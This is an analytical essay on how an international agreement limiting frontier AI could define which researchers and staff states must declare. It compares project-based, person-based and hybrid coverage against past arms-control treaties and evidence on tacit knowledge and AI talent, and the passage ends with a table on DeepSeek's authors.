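# Who Should Count as Frontier AI Personnel under an International Agreement

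## What a list of AI personnel would be for

Most proposals for an international agreement to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of their time, start with computer chips. Chips are expensive, few companies make them, and they are housed by the thousands in buildings that inspectors can visit. Some proposals would also have inspectors identify the people in each country who know how to build such systems. Inspectors could then question these people or notice if several disappeared.

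A personnel list contains the names that a state declares, with each person's role and employer. A covered person is anyone whom the agreement's definition obliges a state to declare. The host state makes the declaration, and a verification body, international or joint, checks whether the parties comply. Its main concern is a covert project, meaning AI development that breaks the agreement and is hidden from inspectors, perhaps by the host state itself. The proposals published so far describe in some detail what inspectors might do with researchers, but they hardly discuss whose names belong on a list.

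### How developers make a frontier model

A model starts as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, whose values are not yet useful. In pretraining, the first large-scale stage, developers have the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of data, and software adjusts the parameters after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic steps. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts the parameters based on the score for each attempt. This stage turns a text predictor into a system that follows instructions and carries out long tasks.

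Much of the work lies around these two stages. Some staff collect, filter and generate the training data. Others build the training infrastructure, which includes the hardware clusters and the software that splits a run among thousands of chips and recovers when one fails. Researchers try out new methods in small experiments before anyone commits a large cluster to them. The "methods used to create frontier models" in *Article II* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* include architectures, optimizers, data curation and generation, parallelism strategies and training algorithms. The list leaves out prompting, which does not change a model's parameters. A person can be expert in one of the listed specialisms and know little about the rest.

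### Declarations, and the case for declaring people

In arms control, a declaration is a state's formal statement of what it holds or does in the area a treaty covers. Inspectors then check that the declared items are as stated and look for anything the state left out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the AI problem in the same way, into declared and undeclared uses of large-scale computing. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a working model. It requires states to declare relevant activities and open facility records during inspections, and it gives inspectors an explicit right to interview facility personnel (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). Those personnel serve as witnesses to a site, whereas a list of AI personnel would go a step further and declare the people themselves.

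People are also harder to account for than chips. Baker and colleagues rate chips as relatively specialised inputs to AI development with a relatively large physical footprint. They give frontier researchers and engineers a medium footprint and rate them as only somewhat specialised, because technical staff also do other work and many people can acquire AI expertise.

The argument for watching people anyway is that chip monitoring can miss small clusters. Scher cites an estimate by Peter Barnett, a colleague, that developers needed fewer than eight H100s (a standard Nvidia data-centre chip), or the equivalent, for around half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that would reliably find every cluster of that size. He also notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so a group that wants to push the frontier eventually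 needs more computing power and becomes easier to detect. A personnel list would be most useful before that happens.

### The fullest draft agreement

The most complete published draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor those above 10²², and confine clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents to monitored facilities. These limits would weaken over time, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. The draft therefore limits research as well.

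Article VIII defines restricted research as improvements to the training of general-purpose systems that would significantly raise capability towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation required, training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, advances in manufacturing AI chips, and the design of better chips. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, is not restricted. A Research Controls division within the verification body sorts restricted research into "controlled", which states must monitor, and "prohibited", which they must prevent. The version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is broader, covering any improvement to frontier methods that raises capability or efficiency and all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning. A definition of personnel based on "restricted research" would therefore cover noticeably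 more people under the website version.

Under Article IX, each party sets up a domestic agency that keeps in touch with researchers in areas adjacent to restricted research, penalises violations and provides a secure way to report accidental discoveries. The Research Controls division develops verification mechanisms, which "could include" interviews of researchers who have "previously worked in restricted research topics" or now work in adjacent areas, monitoring of these researchers' employment status, and auditors inside selected organisations. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's home state might sit in to prevent misconduct. The Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It* extends the monitoring from employment status to "whereabouts".

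Neither version defines who qualifies. "Previously worked" has no minimum period, level of seniority or cut-off date, so it covers both a student who spent one summer on training efficiency and the engineer who ran a company's largest pretraining run. "Adjacent" is even vaguer, and the notes to Article IX leave the parties to define the adjacent areas. Two host states could apply the same words in good faith and produce lists of very different lengths. Scher and colleagues estimate the relevant population at anywhere from hundreds of people to tens of millions, depending on who counts.

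The article does not require a list, either. Interviews and employment monitoring are options for the Research Controls division, and states are obliged only to assist with whichever measures it adopts. But monitoring a group's employment requires a record of who is in it, so in practice a personnel list follows from the draft. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes the text as an illustrative example by people who are not policymakers.

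Governments have so far discussed much more modest measures. By late November 2026, no official text or negotiation that would require states to declare AI personnel had come to light. The United States and China have discussed commitments that don't depend on knowing who the researchers are. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. Both sides' official wording, reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commits them to "exchange views on risks and benefits". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to share practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer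 China-US relations* (2026) reports that when the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

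### High-risk researchers and likely violators

Scher comes closer to a definition than the MIRI draft does, but he doesn't give a test that an official could apply either. His "high-risk researchers" and "high-risk organizations" are those "relatively likely to carry out impactful restricted research". He uses "restricted research" to mean only prohibited research, whereas the draft agreement also includes monitored research. Researchers and organisations can be high-risk because their legitimate work resembles prohibited research, or because they have the expertise and resources to do prohibited research. OpenAI and Anthropic would still be high-risk on the second ground if they stopped frontier research and only served existing models.

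He thinks an agreement would probably require such organisations and individuals to declare themselves to the verification authorities and accept monitoring. Unlike a declaration by the host state, this would place the duty to declare, and the penalty for failing to, on the person. The monitoring could be heavy, since Scher's 28 candidate mechanisms include inspection software on researchers' work devices, advance registration of research plans, review of results before publication, and secured workplaces without personal phones. Negotiators would have good reason to keep the definition narrow if a place on the list carried duties like these, but could broaden it if listing meant only an occasional conversation.

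Scher has three kinds of violator in mind, and a personnel list would work differently against each:

- A state may run a secret programme with good security and hidden data centres. Here the government that runs the covert project also writes the list, and can leave its best people off from the start.
- An established developer, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, is known to inspectors and generally law-abiding. Its staff records exist already, and inspectors can compare them with the work that it declares.
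- Academics and other researchers with few resources may carry on out of conviction. Scher expects them to progress slowly, or through a new approach to AI, if they progress at all. They may have no employer to declare them, and a definition built around large training runs would pass them by.

### How interviews would work

Baker and colleagues give the most practical account of what inspectors would do with the people they reach. They rely on the difficulty of getting a large group to keep a secret. A whistleblower may reveal a violation on purpose, and an interviewee may reveal one by accident, through an answer that does not fit a colleague's answer or the employer's declaration. To protect trade and state secrets, both sides would agree beforehand on a narrow range of questions.

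Their procedure for whistleblowers would also work for interviews. The inspected side sends relevant employees at regular intervals to a building that the verification body has physically secured. Each employee can read the employer's declarations about their own work there and say whether they are accurate. Representatives of both sides supervise the computer but cannot see the screen. Inspectors take only a cryptographic hash of the file, a short digital fingerprint that lets them confirm the employee saw the same declaration the inspectors received. Every visit lasts the same length of time, so nobody can tell from it who had something to report.

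This is hard to reconcile with the MIRI draft, in which the home state may oversee the interview. An observer from the home state protects a researcher from being bullied by foreign inspectors, but also makes it dangerous for the researcher to tell the inspectors anything. The two designs can coexist only if inspectors keep formal interviews separate from private contact.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the value of interviews is uncertain, since it depends on how well accomplices can lie, and a careful violator would involve only a small, vetted group. Better lie detection would help, but they decline to recommend developing it because it could be abused. Scher includes lie detection research among his candidates, but concedes that science has not established polygraphs as reliable screening tools.

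### Four uses and the definitions they need

Together, the proposals imply four uses for a personnel list. The first is to choose interviewees, which requires inspectors to know who would have seen what. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers and engineers on a project could recognise a false declaration about it, staff who manage the cluster might notice undeclared work on known machines, and builders, suppliers and finance staff would also know about a hidden data centre. The list can be long because inspectors will interview only a sample. But it must record people's roles, and inspectors rather than the host state must choose the interviewees.

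Noticing disappearances is a different task, which requires listing the people a covert project would want to recruit, wherever they work now, and keeping their entries current for years. If someone is left off at the outset, the list cannot reveal their later disappearance. There would also be false alarms. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A large part of the profession would then be changing jobs just as monitoring began, so an unexplained absence would be weak evidence of covert work. The graduated response that Baker and colleagues suggest for ambiguous findings seems suited to such cases. It starts with a request for clarification, followed by a closer investigation if the answer is unsatisfactory.

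A list for reaching possible whistleblowers should cover many people, but it needs little more than their contact details. Broad coverage also helps protect whistleblowers, who are harder to identify when many employees visit inspectors regularly. The MIRI draft likewise extends its whistleblower protections well beyond researchers, to contractors, suppliers and others.

The last use, checking declared projects, requires a complete roster of each project but no information about anyone outside it. Inspectors can check whether the number of staff is plausible for the work. They can also check for impostors. Baker and colleagues propose doing this by looking at publication records and social media, and by testing whether people have the knowledge their stated roles imply.

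Different uses of a list call for different people. Suppose a company stops frontier training when the agreement takes effect and keeps one data centre, which runs its existing models. The engineer who led its last pretraining run has left for an investment firm. A programmer maintains the software that serves the models, and a purchasing officer orders the servers. If the list is meant to help notice when people disappear, it should include the engineer, and the other two hardly matter. A roster of the declared data centre would include the programmer but not the engineer. If the company were secretly equipping a second site, the purchasing officer would probably be the first to see it, but a whistleblower programme limited to researchers would not cover her. The right person to interview also depends on the question. The programmer knows whether the machines are doing what the company declared,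 while the engineer knows whether anyone has tried to hire her for another large training run.

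## Covering people by project or by person

An agreement can cover people through the projects they work on, or through what they know and have done. An engineer who leaves a frontier project for an investment firm is a hard case, because her new employer has no frontier project to declare, yet she knows as much about pretraining as she did a month earlier. The choice also determines who holds the records and whether a missing name is evidence of anything. Published AI proposals use both ideas without fully defining either, so a drafter would have to work out the details from the purposes of the list and from older arms control texts.

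### Three definitions

Project-based coverage includes anyone who works, or worked, on a declared project or for a declared organisation. Whether someone is covered depends on records the employer holds, such as a contract or an assignment to a training run. The host state declares the project and attaches a roster with start and end dates. When someone leaves or the project closes, the state adds an end date and owes no further information about that person. If inspectors meet someone at a declared site who is missing from the roster, the declaration was wrong, though perhaps only because of a clerical error. They cannot infer anything from the absence of a gifted engineer elsewhere, because the state never had to name her.

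An agreement could cover people because they work for a particular organisation or because they work on a particular project. Payroll records show who works for an organisation, but covering everyone on them would include lawyers and sales staff. A project roster is shorter but easier to dispute, because large developers share infrastructure teams between projects. For example, it is unclear whether an engineer who spent two weeks repairing a fault in another team's training run should count as having worked on that project.

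Person-based coverage applies to anyone with certain skills or past work, such as having led a frontier-scale run, wherever they work now. It lasts until the person dies, a time limit in the agreement expires, or officials decide that the person's knowledge is out of date. No single employer holds all the records, so a national agency would have to assemble them from company files, universities and publications, and then find out where each person works today. Inspectors can readily show that a state wrongly omitted someone only if coverage depends on a documented fact. If the test is whether someone could lead a frontier-scale run, a state that left out an engineer can reply that it judged her less capable, and inspectors will struggle to show bad faith.

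A hybrid definition covers anyone who is or was associated with a project on a list agreed by the parties, which can include projects that closed before the agreement took effect. People stay covered after they leave the project, until any time limit runs out, so the host state must keep reporting where they work. The employer's files establish who was associated with the project, and a national agency keeps each person's entry current. Omissions are easier to prove under this definition than under a skill test, because inspectors need only show that the person worked on the project, perhaps from a paper's author list or a colleague's account, and not how skilled she was. Proving an omission would show that the list of personnel was false or careless, but inspectors would need other evidence to show that she had joined a covert project.

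The existing AI proposals mix these approaches. Article IX in the draft by Scher and colleagues is largely person-based, since it covers researchers who have worked on restricted topics and names no projects. Scher includes both high-risk organisations and high-risk individuals, so someone could qualify through either route.

### The case for following projects

A good argument for covering people by project, when the aim is to check declared work, is that a project has a limited, countable staff. Baker and colleagues counted the people whom developers publicly credited for three well-known models, and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. A verification body could handle lists of that length. However, the "core" contributors to the same models numbered only 85, 222 and 712, and the developers did not define either group consistently.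 The GPT-4 figures exclude Microsoft, whose cloud division helped with the infrastructure, and the credits probably omit data-centre and product staff. Each developer will therefore draw a project's boundary differently unless the agreement defines it.

The next premise is that inspectors can check a roster against the employer's own records. Paying staff, letting them into buildings and giving them access to code all create records, and inspectors can ask about anyone who appears in one set but not another. Scher suggests that high-risk organisations keep auditable records of important activities, including meeting notes and code changes, and hand over those that inspectors select. Baker and colleagues add financial audits, which test whether an organisation's cash flows add up. They treat audits as a supplement because a company can forge documents, but they expect forgery to be harder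 where staff can also report it through a whistleblower programme. A state and a company acting together could still produce a consistent set of false books, but they would have to keep it consistent across several departments, and everyone involved would know about it.

The argument also assumes that a roster intrudes less on the people named. The state passes on what the employer already knows, nobody has to grade a researcher's ability, and anyone who dislikes being listed can resign and have no further duties. But how intrusive a roster is depends on what else comes with being listed. If inspectors also run monitoring software on employees' work devices, one of the measures Scher considers, the burden may be heavy, though it ends when the employee leaves the job.

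If these premises hold, inspectors can establish who works on declared projects while placing only a modest burden on the people concerned. The premises don't show that inspectors can do the same for undeclared projects, which include all covert ones. A developer could escape the definition by finishing its work inside an organisation that the state has not declared.

Suppose twelve engineers resign from a declared company and join a small defence ministry contractor, taking their knowledge of the company's training methods with them. The company's roster records all twelve departures with the correct dates, but the contractor is undeclared and has no roster. The state's declarations are false only because they omit the contractor's project, and inspectors cannot detect that omission from the lists they hold. They may notice that twelve people left the same team within a few weeks and ask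 why. But rival companies also hire whole teams, and under a purely project-based definition the state need not say where the twelve went.

The same rule gives people a reason to move work. A company that finds declared status burdensome can put sensitive research into a new subsidiary, or a government can place it in an unlisted agency. Defining projects by what they do would close this legal gap, because any body that carries out a frontier-scale run would have to declare itself. Inspectors would still have to discover any run that wasn't declared.

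### The case for following people

Person-based coverage would keep track of the twelve engineers. Scher considers the skills needed to advance the frontier rare, and puts the relevant population at perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people. People take these skills with them when they change projects. Anyone running a covert project in a hurry would want to recruit such people, because newcomers take time to train. If inspectors know where the experienced people are, they have some chance of noticing a project that appears on no roster.

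The argument depends mostly on the step about recruitment, which can fail in some circumstances. A government that plans several years ahead could train its own staff in secret, and they would have no past work to report. It might also need fewer people, since Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. The argument is strongest for the first years of an agreement, when most people with frontier experience would have gained it at known companies and a covert project would have had little time to train replacements.

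The definition also needs a test for skill, which is hard to put into legal language. Scher's phrase "relevant expertise and resources" is as open to interpretation as the wording of Article IX. Vague wording helps a state that intends to cheat, because the state can leave out the people it plans to use and defend each omission as a matter of judgement. A test based on events, such as having led a run above a fixed number of FLOP, would be easier to apply. However, it measures experience rather than ability, and it relies on records from former employers, which may be in another country or have closed.

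The other weakness is the burden on the people listed. Someone who leaves the industry at thirty to teach mathematics would stay on the list, perhaps for decades, because of work that was legal when she did it. Her government would also have an up-to-date record of where she works. Scher warns that without adequate safeguards the measures he describes could be used for political repression or excessive surveillance, and a register that follows people through their careers seems easier to abuse in these ways than a staff roster. A time limit would reduce the burden, but inspectors would then lose track of some people whose knowledge was still useful.

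### What earlier agreements declared

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to declare places. *Article III*, published by the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the treaty, gives each party 30 days from the treaty's entry into force to declare its weapons and production facilities. Each party must also declare any establishment designed, built or used since 1 January 1946 "primarily for development of chemical weapons", including laboratories and test sites. For production facilities, the OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification* requires the names of the facility, its owners and the companies that have operated it since 1946, but that entry does not require the names of chemists or engineers.

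The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors access to people through the site where they work. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets inspectors interview "any facility personnel", but only with representatives of the inspected state present. The state may object to a question as irrelevant, and inspectors may record a refusal in their report. The annex requires a list of the inspectors' names, nationalities and ranks, but does not require one for facility personnel.

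A frontier AI version of this formula would cover buildings used primarily for frontier training, along with the companies that own and run them. The look-back date would be valuable because states would have to declare closed sites and past operators, which could help inspectors find out where experienced people had worked. The word "primarily" would exclude a good deal of frontier training, since a commercial data centre might host a frontier run for three months and serve ordinary customers for the rest of the year. Inspectors would have the right to interview everyone from the site's director to its electricians, but probably not former staff, or an engineer who starts training jobs from another city and has never visited the building.

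Nuclear safeguards come closer to declaring projects. The Model Additional Protocol is a template for agreements that give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information and access than ordinary safeguards do. It requires states to declare certain research on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material. This covers work anywhere that is "funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" the state. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), a general description "at the programme or project level" is enough. An entry gives the project's title, the organisation and its address, the state's connection to the work, and the objectives.

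The guidelines illustrate this with sample entries from an imaginary country, Ruritania. One covers a study of laser enrichment at a government laboratory, and another covers a reactor simulation at a university engineering school. A third covers an international study of nuclear waste, carried out in another country, in which Ruritanian "specialists" took part. None names a researcher. A project that stops during the year appears in one last report, and this provision does not require the state to report what the project's staff did next.

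Of the treaty formulas, this one best suits a defence ministry's AI team, at least on paper. State involvement triggers it, so it would cover a team with no company behind it and no large site. The formula is weaker for private companies, which do most frontier AI development. When the state is not involved in the research, the protocol requires only "every reasonable effort" to provide information, and only about enrichment, reprocessing and the processing of certain wastes. Copying the formula unchanged would put the strict duty on government projects and the looser one on the companies with the most experience.

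The protocol also exempts theoretical and basic research. Under the IAEA guidelines, research must be declared if it would have a direct application if it succeeded and that application relates directly to developing one of the listed nuclear processes. This holds even if the research is only a feasibility study or a computer simulation. Applied to AI, the same test would cover small experiments on more efficient training and leave out most work on medical uses. It would not settle whether to cover research into why a training method works, which may start out of pure curiosity and, a year later, save a developer millions of dollars.

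Security Council resolution 1441 covers people by name. The Council adopted it in November 2002 to give Iraq a last chance to prove that it had disarmed. It gave inspectors from the IAEA and from UNMOVIC, the UN's inspection commission for Iraq, the right to obtain from Iraq the names of "all personnel currently and formerly associated with" its chemical, biological, nuclear and ballistic missile programmes and the connected research, development and production facilities. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) reproduces the wording.

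This is the broadest form of the hybrid. "Associated" is as open-ended as "previously worked" in Article IX, and it does not require a research role. In AI it would cover payroll clerks as well as pretraining leads, and could cover advisers and contractors who never had an employment contract. The wording also applied to Iraq's programmes whether or not Iraq had admitted to them, so hiding a programme did not remove the duty to name its staff. An AI agreement could likewise cover all projects of a certain kind, not only declared ones. Failing to name a covert team's staff would then be a violation in itself, which would matter once inspectors had found the team but would not help them find it.

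The resolution also gave Iraq 30 days to submit a full declaration of its programmes, and specified that false statements or omissions, along with failure to cooperate, would constitute a "further material breach". The declaration had to include sites, stocks and the work of research facilities, but not staff. The inspectors' right to names appears in a separate paragraph on their powers, so withholding names would most naturally have counted as a failure to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI, with milder consequences. An agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, so that inspectors could object without first proving that a hidden project exists. The same rule would suit missing names, since inspectors can usually tell that a list is wrong long before they learn why.

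The Council imposed these terms on Iraq under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind a state without that state's consent, and it had just found Iraq in breach of earlier resolutions. The United States and China would have to accept a names clause voluntarily, because each can veto any attempt to impose one. Resolution 1441 is therefore good evidence that such a clause can be written, but not that powerful states would agree to one.

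The clause also came with unusual access to the people named. Inspectors could interview anyone they chose, inside or outside Iraq, without government observers, and could help the person's family travel abroad. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the inspected state sits in on interviews. An agreement that combined the Iraq personnel clause with the Convention's interview rules would identify a country's experts to a foreign body and then have them answer its questions in front of their own government.

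### Five hard cases

The definitions differ most for people whose jobs have changed or whose projects nobody has declared. The results below assume that the person-based test covers anyone who has held a senior technical role in a frontier-scale run, that the hybrid definition's list includes every past frontier project, and that no time limits apply.

| Case | Project-based | Person-based | Hybrid |
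|---|---|---|---|
| A pretraining lead moves to a robotics firm | Only until she leaves; the roster then shows an end date | Yes, because of her past role | Yes; the state must report the new job |
| An intern works on a declared run | Yes, for the length of the internship | No, because the role was not senior | Yes, and permanently |
| A defence-ministry team has no tie to any company | Only if the state declares the project | Only members with earlier frontier experience, until the team completes a run of its own | Only members who once worked on a listed project, unless the state lists the new one |
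| A founder of a frontier company is between jobs | No current coverage | Depends on whether the founder did senior technical work | Yes, through the former company |
| A researcher changes country | Only if the new employer or project is declared | Yes, if the role was senior; the new host state must know about it | Yes, if the past project is listed; the agreement must say which state reports |

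Inspectors would want to know where the pretraining lead went because robotics firms also train large models. Under the hybrid, they would learn her new employer and role, and could ask whether she was building a system to control robot arms or a general-purpose model. Under project-based coverage, they would have no reason to approach the firm unless it was large enough to be a declared organisation.

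A drawback of the hybrid approach is that a student intern who spent three months cleaning data would be listed permanently, just like the person who designed the training run. Requiring a minimum period of service would exclude most interns, but it would also exclude a specialist who solved one difficult problem in six weeks.

None of the definitions deals well with the defence-ministry team, because each relies on the host state to report its own violation. The person-based definition and the hybrid help only if the ministry recruits people who have worked at known companies. Those recruits are already on the list, and their reported jobs must be false or missing. If the ministry has trained everyone itself, inspectors have no earlier entries to compare. The missing names would become evidence only after inspectors found the project through its chips, a whistleblower or intelligence.

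Some founders wrote the first training code, while others raised the money and hired the people who did. A test of technical experience leaves out the second group, although a covert project might value someone who knows which engineers to recruit. The hybrid includes both groups. However, a founder between jobs has no employer to report their activities, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether they spent a year traveling or working in secret. The agreement would have to require either the founder or a national agency to report.

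When a covered person moves abroad, it can be unclear which state is responsible for them. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires an employee in a second, who operates chips in a third. For prohibited research, their draft makes each state answerable for the part that happens on its territory. A personnel list needs its own rule, because the three states could each assume that another was reporting the employee. One workable rule is for the state of residence to hold the entry. When the person moves, the old state would report the departure, the new state would report the arrival, and the verification body would match the two reports. If the new country has not joined the agreement, the verification body could not use this system to track the person after they leave.

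Copying the nuclear reporting routine would make such gaps worse. States update their research declarations under the Additional Protocol once a year, and the IAEA assumes that any earlier entry an update does not mention is still valid. That is reasonable for laboratories, which rarely move, but under the same rule a researcher who had vanished would stay on the list at her old address until someone reported otherwise. An engineer could also leave, help with an entire training run and return before the next annual update, since Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI computing as the use of thousands of chips for several months. For a list to reveal disappearances, each person's whereabouts at work would have to be confirmed regularly, at intervals shorter than a training run.

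## What makes frontier training know-how scarce

Frequent checks on where people work are worth the trouble only if a covert project would need those particular people. The absence of someone easily replaced tells inspectors very little. The argument for using a list to notice disappearances has four steps:

1. Training a frontier model takes know-how that documents do not convey.
2. Few people have this know-how, and inspectors can find out who they are.
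3. A covert project could not build up the know-how by itself in the time it has.
4. It must therefore recruit from those few people, and some of them will go missing from their declared jobs.

The conclusion depends on the claim about time, because a project that could train its own experts quickly would not need to approach anyone on the list.

### What documents leave out

Sociologists of science distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down in words, equations or computer files, from tacit knowledge, which they gain by practice and pass on by working together. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is the usual example of tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) describes how a group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, yet other laboratories often could not build one without help from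 a student of its inventor, Ernest Lawrence.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the idea to the atomic bomb. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories and studied the history of the Manhattan Project and the programmes that followed it (the findings are presented at length in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*). The designers had computer models of up to a million lines of code, but they thought a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released came within 25 per cent of it. Where the models fell short, they relied on their judgement of which parts of a model to trust and which flaws in a component would matter. One designer tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and could not. A recruit with a suitable physics background took five years to become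 useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Estimates of the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to about seventy.

Some of these witnesses had a reason to exaggerate the need for judgement, since it was an argument against a ban on nuclear tests, which most of them opposed. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and none of the computer specialists claimed that explicit knowledge was enough.

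The spread of nuclear weapons is better evidence, because it does not rest on people's opinions of their own jobs. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet team took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans took to invent it. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, recalled that they had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Britain took five years, with more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan a detailed design, and the Pakistanis still needed several years to master it.

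Missing know-how accounts for only part of these times, because the countries also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, and some gave the work fewer resources than others. MacKenzie therefore declines to estimate how long it takes to design a bomb.

### Where training software differs from laboratory craft

Much of the tacit knowledge in a bomb programme lay in manufacture. Workers had to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles and judge by eye whether a metal surface was clean enough to bond. Software has no equivalent step, because a group that obtains a developer's training code has an exact copy that runs on the same type of chip. Stolen files would probably take an AI project further than Fuchs's diagram took the Soviet team, but the group would still need someone who could adapt the code to a different cluster and work out why a run was failing.

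The judgement of weapons designers has a closer counterpart in AI developers' decisions about which training ideas deserve a large run. Many ideas fail at scale, as Scher notes. Developers can do only a few full-scale runs, just as weapons designers could conduct only a few tests. But a nuclear explosion destroys the instruments closest to it, whereas engineers can record a training run throughout, stop it and restart it from a saved copy. They should learn more from each attempt, which would shorten the apprenticeship.

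Hands-on skill can also be built into a product. Dennis cites PCR (polymerase chain reaction), a basic biotechnology technique. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. Shared software libraries have a similar effect on AI training, because an engineer can use a published method for splitting a training run across chips without being able to invent one.

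Tools are of limited use without skilled people, however. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq acquired vacuum furnaces, a press suitable for making explosive lenses, and computer programs relevant to weapons. According to MacKenzie, a shortage of skilled people still held back both its uranium separation and its bomb design, though an Israeli air raid had also destroyed a reactor in 1981.

### What the hiring contests show

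AI companies behave as though a few researchers are very hard to replace. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer and part of his team from the start-up Character.AI. Shazeer co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs* (2026) reports that he left Google DeepMind for OpenAI in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported two star departures from Google DeepMind within 48 hours that month and described a stream of talent to OpenAI and Anthropic.

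Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that even junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, around twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for purchasing power.

Pay at AI companies is a poor guide to what a covert project would need. Most junior researchers have never run a frontier training project, so companies can hardly be paying them for knowing how to run one. A company that spends billions on chips can justify an enormous salary for someone who makes those chips slightly more productive, even if several other people could do the job nearly as well. Companies also want the best people because they are competing with one another, but a covert project could manage with people who are good enough if an agreement had halted its competitors.

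Nobody seems to have systematically compared how laboratories fared after these departures. Such a comparison would support the scarcity argument if laboratories that lost their best people then fell behind, and weaken it if they carried on as before. Meta's hiring spree for its Superintelligence Labs tests the effect of gaining such people, but in April 2026 Epoch AI still regarded the results as an open question.

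### How quickly laboratories copy one another

Researchers take some know-how with them when they change employers, so competition to hire them makes it less scarce. Know-how also spreads when researchers gossip and when competitors work backwards from what a company has published. Epoch AI gives two examples of how quickly it can spread. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other laboratories followed within months, some of them using several times less training computation. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

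Both examples count against the idea that outsiders must hire insiders. They also suggest that knowing something is possible helps, a point MacKenzie makes about the bomb. Watching other people ride bicycles does not teach anyone to ride, but it shows that riding is possible, which makes early failures less discouraging.

DeepSeek's R1 was one of the models that followed o1. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. A laboratory with far less computing power than the leaders therefore produced, within months of o1, a model that the draft would prohibit.

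Followers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is loosely called distillation. Epoch AI guesses that this cuts the computation needed several-fold, and it may require only a few billion tokens (fragments of text). The follower then needs less of the know-how of the people who built the stronger model. But distillation mainly helps followers catch up, and strong reasoning across many kinds of tasks usually still requires large-scale reinforcement learning and the infrastructure to run it.

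Developers still have to do a lot of work even when they can study what other laboratories have done. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers in this position, use much more computation for experiments than for their final training runs. The Soviet bomb team also had a lot of work left to do after it received Fuchs's diagram. Epoch AI concludes that computing power matters more than either talent or imitation for competing at the frontier. If that is right, experienced people are scarce partly because large clusters are scarce, and only organisations with thousands of chips can give people practice in using them.

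### Where DeepSeek found its staff

DeepSeek is also the best-documented example of a company that came close to the frontier with mostly home-trained staff. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) studied the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers. They found profiles for 211 of them in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, and institutional affiliation histories for 201. In June 2026 they published an update through Stanford's Hoover Institution, adding the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models.

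| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors credited | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Affiliated only with Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 | 80 |
| Credited on every paper | 31 | 31 |

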